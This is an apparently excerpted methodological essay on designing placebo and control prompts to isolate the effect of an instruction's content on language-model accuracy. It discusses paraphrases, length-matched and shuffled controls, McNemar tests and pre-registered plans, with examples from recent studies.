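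A selected string may score higher because it helps the model, or by luck on the questions used to choose it. The individual GSM8K scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that Lu and colleagues tested each string on only 64 questions. If every string had an independent 37.8% chance of producing a correct answer to each question, the best of 160 would score about 54% by luck alone. Real strings' scores would vary less, since some questions are easy or hard whatever the prompt, but luck could still account for much of the 47.3% if the same questions were used for both selection and scoring. Luck doesn't explain the classification result or the spurious prompts, because the researchers scored those winners on fresh questions. Those texts do seem to help the particular model on the particular task, but they aren't representative of unrelated text in general.

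This bias can run in either direction. The cat fact and the other examples came from a search for text that causes errors, and a placebo chosen that way would make almost any instruction look helpful by comparison. A fair placebo is either chosen before anyone sees its score or drawn from a set whose average score the researcher reports.

### "Think duck duck goose"

Whether a phrase is inert also depends on what the model learned in training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested this with Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. They trained one of those versions on 10 billion more tokens, replacing every "step by step" in the data with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game. They compared the result with a model trained the same way on the unedited data.

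The model trained on the unedited data solved 12% of MATH-500 problems when the prompt contained "Think step by step" and 6% when it contained "Think duck duck goose". The model trained on the edited data solved 15% and 17%. These figures come from sampling 32 answers per problem rather than from greedy decoding. If a researcher had used the goose phrase as a placebo for the real instruction, the content effect would have been 6 percentage points in the first model and −2 in the second, although both models received the same two prompts.

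It is more practical to judge a phrase's content by what the words mean to an ordinary reader than by how they were used in the training data, and to measure the model's response separately. A defender of the placebo could reasonably object that the edit gave "duck duck goose" a new meaning. The phrase appears in the edited data wherever people had written "step by step", so the model could be expected to treat it as a request for step-by-step work. On that view, the phrase was no longer content-free or inert. But researchers would then be unable to tell whether a phrase is content-free by reading it, since they would have to know how it was used in the training data. Under either definition, a phrase that worked as a placebo for one model needs testing again on the next.

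Arbitrary words can also disrupt a model's reasoning. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues made the model begin its response with "Chicken". Before any edit to the training data, the model solved only 2.4% of MATH-500 problems this way, and in one case it invented a problem about chicken nuggets instead of solving the factorization problem in the prompt. After the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the training data, the model solved 37.2% with the same opening. "Okay" often introduces worked reasoning in that data, so the replacement put "chicken" in the same role.

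Wang and colleagues' results make it harder to assume that an instruction works because the model understands and follows the advice. However, they edited the training data of only two models, Olmo-3-7B and SmolLM3-3B, and the accuracies in the goose experiment are low. The results don't show that "Think step by step" works only through association in other models.

### The argument from equal performance

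If a placebo does as well as the instruction, that does not necessarily show that the instruction's content has no effect. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested a small French-only language model on English questions. Before the questions came statements linking French and English words, which were meant to help the model transfer what it had learned. With the answer template held constant, relevant statements raised accuracy by 2.33 percentage points over the bare condition, and random, unrelated ones raised it by 2.60. The paper concludes that the semantic content of the statements is "irrelevant".

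Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. The instruction and the placebo raise accuracy by the same amount over the bare condition.
2. The placebo lacks the instruction's content but shares its other features, such as length and position.
3. Those shared features raise accuracy as much in the instruction as they do in the placebo.
4. Therefore the shared features account for the instruction's whole gain, and its content does no work.

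Premise 1 is about the true effects, which an experiment can only estimate. In the French study, a third set of statements, all tautologies, gained 1.60 points. The relevant statements therefore gained 0.27 points less than one kind of empty text and 0.73 points more than another. Both differences are small, but the second would hardly have led anyone to use the word "irrelevant".

The second premise fails if the placebo still contains an active ingredient. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model did worse when it read several proposed solutions to a problem before answering than when it solved the problem from scratch. Solutions to unrelated problems, matched for word count, caused much of the same loss. However, 104 of the 192 wrong answers under the placebo matched an answer to one of those unrelated problems, so the placebo, like the original prompt, still gave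 the model answers to copy. The result suggests that proposed solutions can do harm even when they concern the wrong problem, but it doesn't show that their content makes no difference.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because two texts can produce the same score for different reasons. In a hypothetical case, a model solves 120 of 200 problems in the bare condition and 130 with either added text. "Check your reasoning carefully" leads it to correct arithmetic errors in ten problems. The placebo shortens its responses, so ten answers that had exceeded the length limit now fit. The gains are equal, but the instruction's gain comes entirely from its content.

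In *The Quine Test*, two kinds of prompt text produced similar scores but changed model choices in partly different ways. When a model read another model's self-description of about 500 words, its choices matched that other model's with an average fidelity of 0.875. Unrelated prose of the same nominal length gave 0.883. But the shifts that different self-descriptions caused in the same model had a correlation of 0.53 with one another and only 0.29 with the shift caused by unrelated prose. The self-descriptions therefore had a partly distinct effect that was not visible in the fidelity scores.

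Equal performance doesn't prove that the content has no effect, but it weakens the case for one. The evidence for an effect was the gain over the bare condition. If content-free text of the same length and position produces the same gain, then a researcher should have expected roughly that gain whether or not the advice helped. Under the routes objection, the advice could still have helped, but that possibility isn't evidence that it did. Maintaining the claim requires a different kind of result, such as responses that contain real checks and corrections on the problems that changed from wrong to right. A difference in which problems changed isn't enough, since Zhang and colleagues found that different pieces of meaningless text also affect different questions.

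This reply works only where the instruction could plausibly affect the model in the same way as the placebo. A row of words with the same length and position as the instruction is a good candidate for such a placebo. A spurious prompt that demands a terse answer isn't, because an instruction to reason step by step pushes responses in the opposite direction. The terse prompt's higher score therefore gives no reason to think that the step-by-step instruction was useless. In the French study, the random statements shared the format, position and type of wording of the relevant ones, so the researchers were right to withdraw their claim that the model was using the translations. Still, "irrelevant" is a slightly stronger word than their numbers support.

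### Claims that a content-free placebo supports

Checking a placebo's text before running it can miss defects that make it a bad control. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small code-writing models, replaced only the block of facts about the failed program and kept the task, the layout and the surrounding text fixed. Automated checks confirmed that the placebo contained the intended text and no forbidden words, but the pilot version had accidentally destroyed the task. With a defect like that, a useless instruction could beat the placebo by a wide margin.

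Harm from a placebo can be harder to detect when it is less obvious. Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 problems in the bare condition, 112 with a content-free placebo and 120 with the instruction. By the formula, the content effect is eight problems, or 4 percentage points. That may be correct, if adding any text lowers the score by eight problems and the instruction's advice raises it by the same amount. But this particular placebo may instead distract the model while the instruction does nothing. Comparison with the bare condition shows that the placebo wasn't inert, but not which explanation is right. Testing other placebos with different wording would help, because an effect peculiar to one text should not recur with all of them.

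A researcher who knows only that a placebo is content-free can claim that the instruction did better than, worse than or about as well as that text, for that model and set of questions. If the instruction did better by more than chance would explain, the cause must be some difference between the two texts, such as the advice in the instruction or an oddity of the placebo. The researcher can't assume that the model would have scored the same as it did with the placebo if it had been given no added text or another content-free sentence.

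## What each comparison condition isolates

A placebo is one of several comparisons a researcher can run, and each tests a different explanation for a change in accuracy. Suppose a researcher adds "List your assumptions before answering" to a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy rises. The table shows how to write eight comparisons for this instruction.

| Condition | Text for this example | Held fixed | Left free | Rival explanation it tests |
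|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | Either prompt, run again | The whole input | Rounding, server load, sampling | Answers vary from run to run |
| Bare condition | None | Question, answer format | Everything about the added text | The model would have scored as well anyway |
| Paraphrase | "Before you answer, state what you are assuming." | The advice | Wording | Only this wording works |
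| Unrelated sentence | "The library opens on Monday." | Position, word count | Topic, advice, mood | Any sentence would do |
| Length-matched prose | A guide to packing a suitcase | Length, layout, position | Topic, advice | Any long, structured text would do |
| Shuffled words | "Before assumptions answering your list." | Vocabulary, length, position | Grammar, predictability | The words work without the sentence |
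| Active control | "Restate the question before answering." | A task to do first | Which task it is | Any preliminary writing would do |
| Resampling baseline | None, but several fresh attempts | Number of attempts | Advice, access to earlier answers | Extra attempts raise the score |

### Repeats, the bare condition and paraphrases

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) shows why identical repeats matter. The study tested "skills", files of reusable guidance, on data-science tasks. Huang ran each combination of task, model and prompt three times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Pass-or-fail results differed among the three runs in 6.6% of 2,520 combinations.

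The total effect of the instruction is accuracy with it minus accuracy in the bare condition, which omits it. Someone who only wants to know whether to use the prompt needs little more than this comparison and some repeated runs.

A paraphrase keeps the advice and changes the words. If the gain disappears when the researcher writes "state what you are assuming" instead, it depended on the original wording, and the researcher shouldn't credit it to listing assumptions in general. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), a study of how models respond to repeated words, used three wordings of its classification task. In an instruction-trained model, the measured effect stayed between −0.32 and −0.27 under all three, so it probably didn't come from one template's wording.

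A researcher can also add text without adding content by giving the same instruction twice. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) reports 3,793 correct answers out of 6,300 with one copy of the instruction and the same number with two. The number of correct answers still changed in 341 of the 2,100 model-question pairs, rising with the second copy in 170 and falling in 171. The models also followed the instruction more closely with two copies, even though they got no more answers right overall. The share of responses that passed an automated check for all eight required elements rose from 90.2% to 93.2%.

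### Unrelated sentences and length-matched prose

"The library opens on Monday" has five words, like the instruction, and can go in the same place, so it works as length-matched prose. If the researcher expands the instruction into a 600-word guide with steps and an example, they must expand the control too. It could be a guide to packing a suitcase with the same headings, number of steps and kind of example.

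Huang built a control of this type. The real skills contained a procedure, worked examples and reference notes. The control gave guidance on office supplies in the same layout, with a token count within 1% of the real skill's. The models passed 68.3% of tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the office-supply text. The real skill scored 0.6 points above the control and 0.8 points below no skill, and both differences are small enough to be chance.

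Researchers disagree about whether a length-matched control should be coherent text. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text, or another length-matched control, for any study that attributes changes inside a model to the examples in its prompt, because adding examples also makes the prompt longer. Huang avoided random strings because they might distract the model in an unrealistic way, but declined to call the office-supply text a harmless placebo. Coherent prose seems the better default because it is closer to a real instruction, but it can contain hidden advice, so it makes sense to run both coherent and random controls.

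### Shuffling the instruction's words

Shuffling a message's words removes its grammar while keeping its vocabulary. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, used this control on the small model Qwen3.5-4B. They gave it 50 tasks and a command-line tool that always failed. Once the model had failed at least five times and become less certain about its next token, they told it that the failure wasn't its fault and added, "You can stop if you want". The model abandoned 36% of the tasks with this message, 8% with no message, and 8% with the same words in random order. The message's length and vocabulary alone therefore can't explain the difference.

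The shuffled message still didn't match the original perfectly. The model gave it more attention (an internal weight on earlier text), 0.548 compared with 0.427 for the original, which Santana and Vico attribute to its surprising word order.

Two conditions were meant to separate what the message said from its tone. The model abandoned 14% of tasks after an impersonal version of the reassurance and 12% after a first-person version of a purely technical message. The paper concludes that the effect requires both the reassurance and the first-person voice. But the impersonal version says "The option to stop is available", which the paper acknowledges is a weaker permission. The simplest explanation is that the model stopped because the message told it that it could. A message containing only that permission would have tested this, but it wasn't one of the six conditions.

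Shuffled text can also keep much of its meaning. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models received written reasoning for AIME 2025 problems with the words in random order and still solved 62% to 90% of the problems. When random words replaced the originals, accuracy was below 3%. A model could probably work out what "Before assumptions answering your list" means, so if that text raised accuracy as much as the instruction did, the instruction's meaning might still be responsible. Santana and Vico's result avoids this problem because their shuffled message had no effect on abandonment.

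### Active controls

"Restate the question before answering" makes the model write something relevant first but doesn't ask it to state assumptions. It is a suitable control for testing the claim that stating assumptions matters more than preliminary writing in general. If the two instructions score equally, the result is harder to interpret than a tie with a placebo, because restating the question may itself help.

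Researchers sometimes call an active control a placeholder. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), models read statements about two groups of animals and chose a teammate from one of them. The proportion of statements describing good behaviour was the same for both groups, but one group had twice as many statements, and the models favoured it. A reminder to compare proportions instead of totals made three models choose the smaller group 8 to 22 percentage points more often.

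The control was a reminder of roughly the same length that asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear choice with a brief explanation. It isn't content-free, because asking for an explanation could easily change how a model chooses. Mai and colleagues also compared the two reminders' effects on the models' internal activations, not on their choices. The control's effects on activations were smaller or less consistent, but we still don't know how much of the 8 to 22 points a generic reminder would have produced.

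The choice of control can matter a great deal. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested a method similar to the running example. The method makes a model sort information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals before choosing an action. The sham versions had the same number of fields and about the same number of tokens, but their fields were unrelated to kinds of evidence. The table gives averages for 12 models. The flip rate is the share of paired runs in which the model chose different actions.

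| Fields to fill in | Similarity of repeated answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | 0.080 |
| Colour, animal, weather, food, mood | 0.962 | 0.082 |
| Time, place, participant, activity, object | 0.962 | 0.419 |
| Arbitrary symbols | 0.962 | 0.116 |
| Facts, assumptions, emotional signals | 0.974 | 0.069 |

The three shams look interchangeable on similarity, but their flip rates differ. The real method's flip rate is 35 percentage points lower than the time-and-place sham's, but only 1.3 points lower than the colour-and-animal sham's. Lee and Park suggest that details such as time and place lead the model to reconsider its decision, but they haven't tested this.

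A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the shams ran in a single turn, while the real method ran in two, with the model's first structured answer included in the second prompt. In a single-turn result reported elsewhere in the same paper, the real method has a flip rate of 0.385, close to that of the worst sham. Its apparent advantage may therefore come from showing the model its earlier answer. The study also measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same bad decision would score well.

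### Extra attempts

When the instruction is "List your assumptions before answering", the model answers once, so the test needs no resampling baseline beyond the bare condition. If the researcher then asks the model to review its list and answer again, the model gets two attempts, and the right comparison is two fresh attempts at the original question. *Form, Not Content?* applies the same principle to code repair by allowing the same number of outputs with and without feedback.

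Fresh attempts require random sampling rather than greedy decoding. The researcher also needs a rule for choosing one final answer without looking at the answer key. The baseline has an unfair advantage if it counts as correct when either attempt is correct, while the tested method is scored on only one answer.

### Features that a control can match

Word counts are easy to match, but different models divide the same words into different numbers of tokens. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) found that a four-digit number took five tokens in Qwen and SmolLM2 models but three in OLMo and Llama models. A placebo that matches the instruction's length in one model may therefore be longer or shorter than the instruction in another. *RoutePrism* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, adds neutral padding to match token counts exactly for one named tokenizer. In a further test,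 it adds shared text before and after the memory so that the question also starts at the same point. However, the padding may have its own effect.

Position can matter even more than length. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that moving an instruction away from the text it applied to changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points when models classified short texts, and by between −6 and +4 points on two reasoning benchmarks. Even the smaller range is wide enough to hide or imitate the effect of a short instruction, so the placebo should go exactly where the instruction goes.

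The placebo prompt should also have the same chat role as the instruction being tested, since a model may give a system prompt more authority than a user's message. Santana and Vico sent all their messages in the user role for this reason, but two of the messages began with "System notice:", so the apparent sender still varied.

Grammatical mood is harder to match. "The library opens on Monday" has the same number of words as "List your assumptions before answering", but it is a statement rather than a command. "Water your plants before leaving" is a command of the same length with nearly the same grammar, but the model can't carry it out and may comment on it instead. A command that the model can carry out, such as restating the question, is an active control.

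The answer format should be identical in every condition. *Right Tool, Right Job* first found gains of 5 to 9 points from its vocabulary statements, but the prompts with statements used a French answer template, while those without used an English one. When both used the same template, the gain fell to about 2 points. In the running example, the model may write a list of numbers before its answer, so the scoring program has to find the final answer equally well with and without a list.

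No control can meet all these requirements. A placebo that reuses every word of the instruction has to break its grammar. Substituting new words can preserve the grammar, but they may make a new demand on the model. A researcher therefore has to decide which features matter for the claim and use several placebos that differ in the other features.

### Placebos that lower accuracy

A placebo that harms the model's performance makes the instruction look better than it is, and long placebos are especially risky. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted filler between the information in a problem and the question about it. With 7,500 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7 points on GSM8K, and Claude 3.5's fell by 41.7 points on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The harm wasn't universal, since Gemini gained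 7.7 points on GSM8K. All these models are now old.

Du, Tian and colleagues conclude that length alone lowers accuracy. With 30,000 added tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU dropped by 24.2%. It could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, which suggests that the drop didn't come from losing track of the problem.

Liu disputes this, at least for tasks that involve finding a fact in a long text. Qwen2.5-1.5B found the right fact at least 96% of the time in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 11% to 21% of the time when the surrounding statements resembled that fact. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with as much blank space, so the filler that looks like the emptiest placebo did the most harm. These results come from small models, and Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

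The MMLU figures show how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a 4,096-token instruction contains useless advice and lowers accuracy to 57.5%, exactly as neutral prose does. Its content effect (accuracy with the instruction minus accuracy with the placebo) is 21.5 points against a blank-space placebo and zero against neutral prose. The total effect is −1.6 points, so the model would do better without the instruction.

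Much shorter filler can also lower accuracy. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply once a prompt contained more than 64 padding tokens, although one small model kept improving up to 256. A five-word placebo is unlikely to lower accuracy through its length, but every placebo experiment should still include the bare prompt. If the instruction beats the placebo but not the bare prompt, the researcher has no evidence that adding the instruction improves accuracy.

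### Choosing conditions from the claim

Changing one part of the prompt at a time makes it much easier to identify what caused a difference in the model's output. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that predicts whether cancer patients will die within 90 days of leaving hospital by showing the model the notes and outcomes of five similar patients. Earlier work had compared this method with a prompt that contained no examples and was also worded differently.

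Zhan and colleagues measured the effects of wording, examples, and patient similarity separately. Average accuracy was 46.9% with the original wording and no examples. Switching to the wording of the method's own prompt raised it to 75.1%, adding five random patients as examples raised it to 82.7%, and replacing them with similar patients raised it to 82.8%. Patient similarity therefore accounts for 0.1 points of the 35.9-point gain. The examples raised accuracy by making the model predict death less often, since it had been predicting death far too often. They didn't make it better at ranking patients by risk.

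They also shuffled the outcomes among the five similar patients to test whether the model was learning from the link between each patient's notes and outcome. This made no detectable difference. But in 48% of cases all five patients had the same outcome, so shuffling left the prompt unchanged, and any real effect would have looked about half its true size when averaged over all cases. Researchers should check how often a control changes the prompt before interpreting a null result.

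A researcher can choose a comparison by writing the claim as "X rather than Y caused the change" and finding a condition that contains only one of the two. For example, if the claim is that advice to list assumptions caused the change, the researcher can use several unrelated sentences to test whether any added sentence would have the same effect, and a paraphrase to test whether the exact wording matters. To test whether writing anything before the answer would have the same effect, the researcher needs an active control, such as restating the question. If the claim is that reviewing the list caused the change, the researcher can use two fresh attempts to test whether a second try would have the same effect.

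## Measuring the effect that remains after the placebo

In an invented experiment with 500 questions, a model gets 350 right in the bare condition, 356 with a placebo and 368 with an instruction. The instruction's total effect is 18 questions, or 3.6 percentage points. The placebo also gains six questions over the bare condition, so the added-text effect is 1.2 points. The remaining 12 questions are the content effect, 2.4 points. If A stands for accuracy, then

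$$\underbrace{A_{\text{instruction}} - A_{\text{bare}}}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{A_{\text{placebo}} - A_{\text{bare}}}_{\text{added-text effect}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{instruction}} - A_{\text{placebo}}}_{\text{content effect}}$$

This equation is true of any three numbers, because the placebo's accuracy cancels out. It would hold even for a bad placebo, so it isn't evidence that the two parts have separate causes. A researcher who attributes a third of the gain to adding text and two thirds to the advice is also assuming that text and advice don't interact.

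The effects of the advice and of extra text can easily overlap. Suppose the model skips its working on six of the questions, and any extra sentence makes it write the working out. The advice might have fixed those six questions even if extra text had no effect of its own. In that case the advice is enough to produce all 18 gains, but subtracting the six placebo gains leaves only 12 attributed to it. The content effect measures what the advice adds once some text is already there, which may differ from what the advice would do alone.

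Medical researchers can test for this kind of interaction because they can give a drug secretly. In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) injected painful salt water into the jaw muscles of 48 volunteers. Each volunteer had four injections, one for each combination of receiving the painkiller lidocaine or not and being told they were receiving a painkiller or not. On a measure that combines the strength and duration of pain, hidden lidocaine reduced pain by about 4,650 units, and the false announcement alone reduced it by 1,626. If these effects simply added, the two together would have reduced pain by about 6,280, but lidocaine given openly reduced it by only 5,455. The usual subtraction would put the drug's effect at 5,455 − 1,626, or about 3,830, which is 18% too low. The evidence for this shortfall is weak (p = 0.049, and 0.065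 for peak pain), but the example shows how the error would arise.

A model can't receive an instruction without receiving text, so prompt experiments have no equivalent of the hidden injection. A partial substitute is to compare a bare prompt with prompts that add the instruction, neutral filler, or both. If adding the instruction produces 18 more correct answers without the filler but only 12 more with it, the effects of the instruction and the filler aren't additive.

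### A paired test of gains and losses

The model answers the same 500 questions in every condition, so the researcher can compare the results question by question. Suppose the gains and losses are as follows:

| Comparison | Gains | Losses | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction against bare | 44 | 26 | +3.6 points | 0.3 to 6.9 | 0.04 |
| Placebo against bare | 36 | 30 | +1.2 points | −2.0 to 4.4 | 0.54 |
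| Instruction against placebo | 46 | 34 | +2.4 points | −1.1 to 5.9 | 0.22 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which treats each question that changed between right and wrong as a coin toss. In the first row, 70 questions changed, and 70 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 44 to 26 about 4% of the time. With G gains, L losses and N questions, the 95% interval is approximately

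$$\frac{G - L}{N} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{G + L - (G-L)^2/N}}{N}$$

If the researcher ignored the pairing and compared 350 out of 500 with 368 out of 500 as though the questions were different, p would be about 0.2 instead of 0.04. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared the paired and unpaired formulas on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions.

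The choice of calculation for the test can also matter. Kotawala gives a case where two models differ by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions. The usual approximation gives p = 0.049 and the exact calculation gives p = 0.054, so a researcher free to pick either one can decide whether the result counts as significant. The table above uses the exact calculation.

The table doesn't prove that the advice did nothing. The instruction beat the bare condition at the usual threshold of 0.05 but failed to beat the placebo. If that meant the advice had no effect, the gain must have come from the extra text. But the middle row shows that the placebo also failed to beat the bare condition, and by a wider margin, so the same reasoning would imply that the extra text did nothing either. If the total effect is real, the two conclusions can't both be right, because the effects of the advice and the extra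 text have to add up to it.

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that an effect is zero. The third row is compatible with no content effect, but also with one of 5.9 points, which is larger than the estimated total effect. The table also doesn't show that the content effect is smaller than the total effect, because the difference between them is the added-text effect, and its interval, from −2.0 to 4.4, includes zero.

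*Form, Not Content?* sensibly requires a treatment to beat first the untreated baseline (the "signal gate") and then its matched placebo (the "content gate"). In the invented experiment, the instruction passes the first gate and fails the second, so the researcher has no grounds to claim that its advice helped. The paper goes further and attributes such a result to form rather than content, but a failed test doesn't establish that. The abstract is more careful and states that the paper's null results are not evidence of equivalence.

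### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues have done the most thorough work on this kind of comparison, though they study a slightly different type of experiment. A researcher changes one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, counts how often the model's answer changes, and usually concludes that the model is sensitive to gender.

That conclusion assumes that every way of delivering a treatment has the same effect, which specialists in causal inference call treatment variation irrelevance. A researcher can make a patient female by changing the pronouns or by adding a line that states the patient's sex. If a model responds differently to the two versions, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Since every prompt edit is a compound treatment, Yang and colleagues measure how often a harmless edit changes the answer and then test whether the edit of interest changes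 it more often, rather than trying to find a pure edit.

The paper's opening example uses 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, chosen so that the patient's gender shouldn't matter. Swapping the gender terms changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase as a control, the first result would look like gender bias in about one case in seven.

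The abstract leaves out the second model tested, a 70-billion-parameter version that changed its answer on 7.4% of questions after a gender swap and on 6.0% after a paraphrase (p = 0.038). This larger model changed its answers less often than the smaller one, but it did show a small response to gender beyond the effect of the paraphrase. The p-value is one-sided, so it counts only chance results in the expected direction. A two-sided test, like the one in the invented experiment, would roughly double it.

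#### Matching the size of the edit

A paraphrase is a fair control only if it changes about as much text as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite 100 patient descriptions, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens. They then asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage the problem at home. As more tokens changed, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14%. A mismatched comparison would therefore understate the effect of an edit that changes less text than the paraphrase and overstate the effect of one that changes more.

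For each edit, GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the same share of tokens, within half a percentage point. It succeeded for 97.5% of the smallest edits, nearly all of which were gender changes, but for only 22% of the largest. The failed paraphrases changed too little text, which made the control too weak. This mismatch may explain part of the difference when an edit had a larger effect than the control, but it can't explain why an edit failed to exceed the control.

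#### The MedPerturb results

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that earlier researchers had used to argue that models are sensitive to gender and writing style. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests.

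Only five of the 120 tests found an effect larger than that of the matched paraphrase, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model. Because running many tests will produce some false alarms, Yang and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 12, the number of tests in each group. The tests aren't independent, since the five measures describe the same answers.

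They also tried a simpler control, an unrelated sentence at the start of the prompt: "A family member came with me to the appointment." Both style edits seemed to have much larger effects when compared with this sentence than with the matched paraphrase. Colourful language changed the smaller model's answer about home care 26 points more often than the sentence did, and 17 points more often than the paraphrase did. Much of the extra difference probably comes from length, because the style edits changed far more text than adding one short sentence did. The gender edits didn't clearly have a larger effect than either control.

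Repeating the original prompt was the weakest control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not produce more change than the paraphrase. The two comparisons use different statistics, so changing the control may not explain all 12. Still, a researcher who only checks that an effect exceeds run-to-run variation will probably credit many edits with effects that any rewording would have had.

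#### Changes that a flip rate misses

If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate stays at zero. *The Quine Test* compares choices under different prompts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which does register the shift. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, it detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The difference between the two measures was greatest where a model gave nearly the same answer to everyone. On one of the three care questions, the smaller Llama model answered "yes" to 99 of the 100 patients, so hardly any answers were close enough to the boundary to flip.

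Their test on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, shows a real effect of this kind. Qwen3-32B classified the people in 4,472 biographies as professors or nurses. Changing the gender terms flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a matched paraphrase did. But changing the terms to female reduced the model's odds for "professor" by roughly 40%, far beyond chance. The model usually gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size rarely changed its answer.

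This result matters for the rest of the paper because it shows that the method can detect an effect. In an even simpler check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the model, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

The null results come from only one hundred patients, too few to rule out a modest gender effect. A paraphrase of a medical description may also accidentally change its meaning, so a gender effect would have to be larger to stand out from the control. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rightly describe the gender effects as indistinguishable from paraphrasing rather than absent.

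### More flips and higher accuracy are different outcomes

Yang and colleagues mostly test whether an edit changes answers more than a control does. Someone testing "check your reasoning" usually wants to know whether answers improve, which requires a different test. In the invented experiment, the instruction switched the answers to 14.0% of the questions between right and wrong, relative to the bare condition, and the placebo switched 13.2%. Comparing these flip rates would show almost no difference, even though the instruction scored 2.4 points higher. Conversely, a high flip rate can leave accuracy unchanged if gains and losses cancel.

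To measure a change in accuracy, the researcher should compare gains with losses, as McNemar's test does. A flip rate is the right measure for a claim about stability, and it can be compared with the flip rates of the placebo and of an identical repeat. Probabilities can still provide a more sensitive measure of accuracy if the measure shows whether the model moved toward the right answer or away from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence isn't suitable because it gives the same value in both cases. On multiple-choice questions, the researcher can record the probability of the correct option under each prompt. On problems that need long written solutions, the researcher can use the share of correct answers over repeated samples.

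### Writing the plan first

There are many ways to choose a placebo, a test and a scoring rule, and a researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can get almost any answer. The plan should therefore fix at least the following before the main run:

- the exact text of every prompt
- the model, decoding settings and length limit
- the questions, and how many there are
- the main comparison and the version of the test
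- the rule for extracting answers, including what happens to unreadable ones
- the smallest content effect that would matter

*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) is a good model for scoring. Its public plan fixed the prompts, the scoring and the number of answers that each percentage is based on. An answer the program couldn't read counted as wrong, and the researchers could not drop it.

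A written plan can still be ambiguous. Singh checked published claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, and counted how many rested on too few test questions. One clause in Singh's plan could be read two ways. The count went from one to five and then to four. Four was the published figure for ten days, until Singh withdrew the reading behind it and returned to one. Readers can follow these changes because the plan records each one with its date and whether the results were already known. A researcher who changes a placebo halfway through should record the change in the same way.

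### Several placebos, treated as a sample

In the invented experiment, the content effect depends on one placebo, with which the model answered 356 questions correctly. With another placebo, it might have answered 350 or 362 correctly, which would make the content effect 3.6 or 1.2 points. Repeating the same placebo won't show how much the result depends on its wording, so the researcher needs several placebos, written in advance and each run on every question.

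This lesson comes from psychology, where Clark pointed out in 1973 that researchers who test a few particular words or sentences often draw conclusions about language in general, without allowing for the chance that other words would have behaved differently. The mistake is known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found a similar problem in GSM-Symbolic, a well-known study that rewrote 100 school mathematics problems in 50 versions each and reported that models did worse on the new versions. The 5,000 problems weren't independent tests, because they came from only 100 originals. When Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models and allowed for differences between the originals, only eight showed a significant change, even without a correction for testing 20 models.

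Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average effect while letting each original problem have its own difficulty. The same kind of model can handle placebos by giving each question its own difficulty and each wording its own effect. The uncertainty about the content effect then includes the variation between wordings.

A simpler check is to see whether the instruction scores higher than every placebo. If the instruction were just another content-free text, it would be no more likely than any placebo to score highest. With five placebos, it would do so by luck one time in six. Reducing that chance to one in 20 takes 19 placebos, which is more than most studies use, but each additional placebo requires only one more pass through the questions.

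If the claim is about the advice in general, the instruction needs several paraphrases too.

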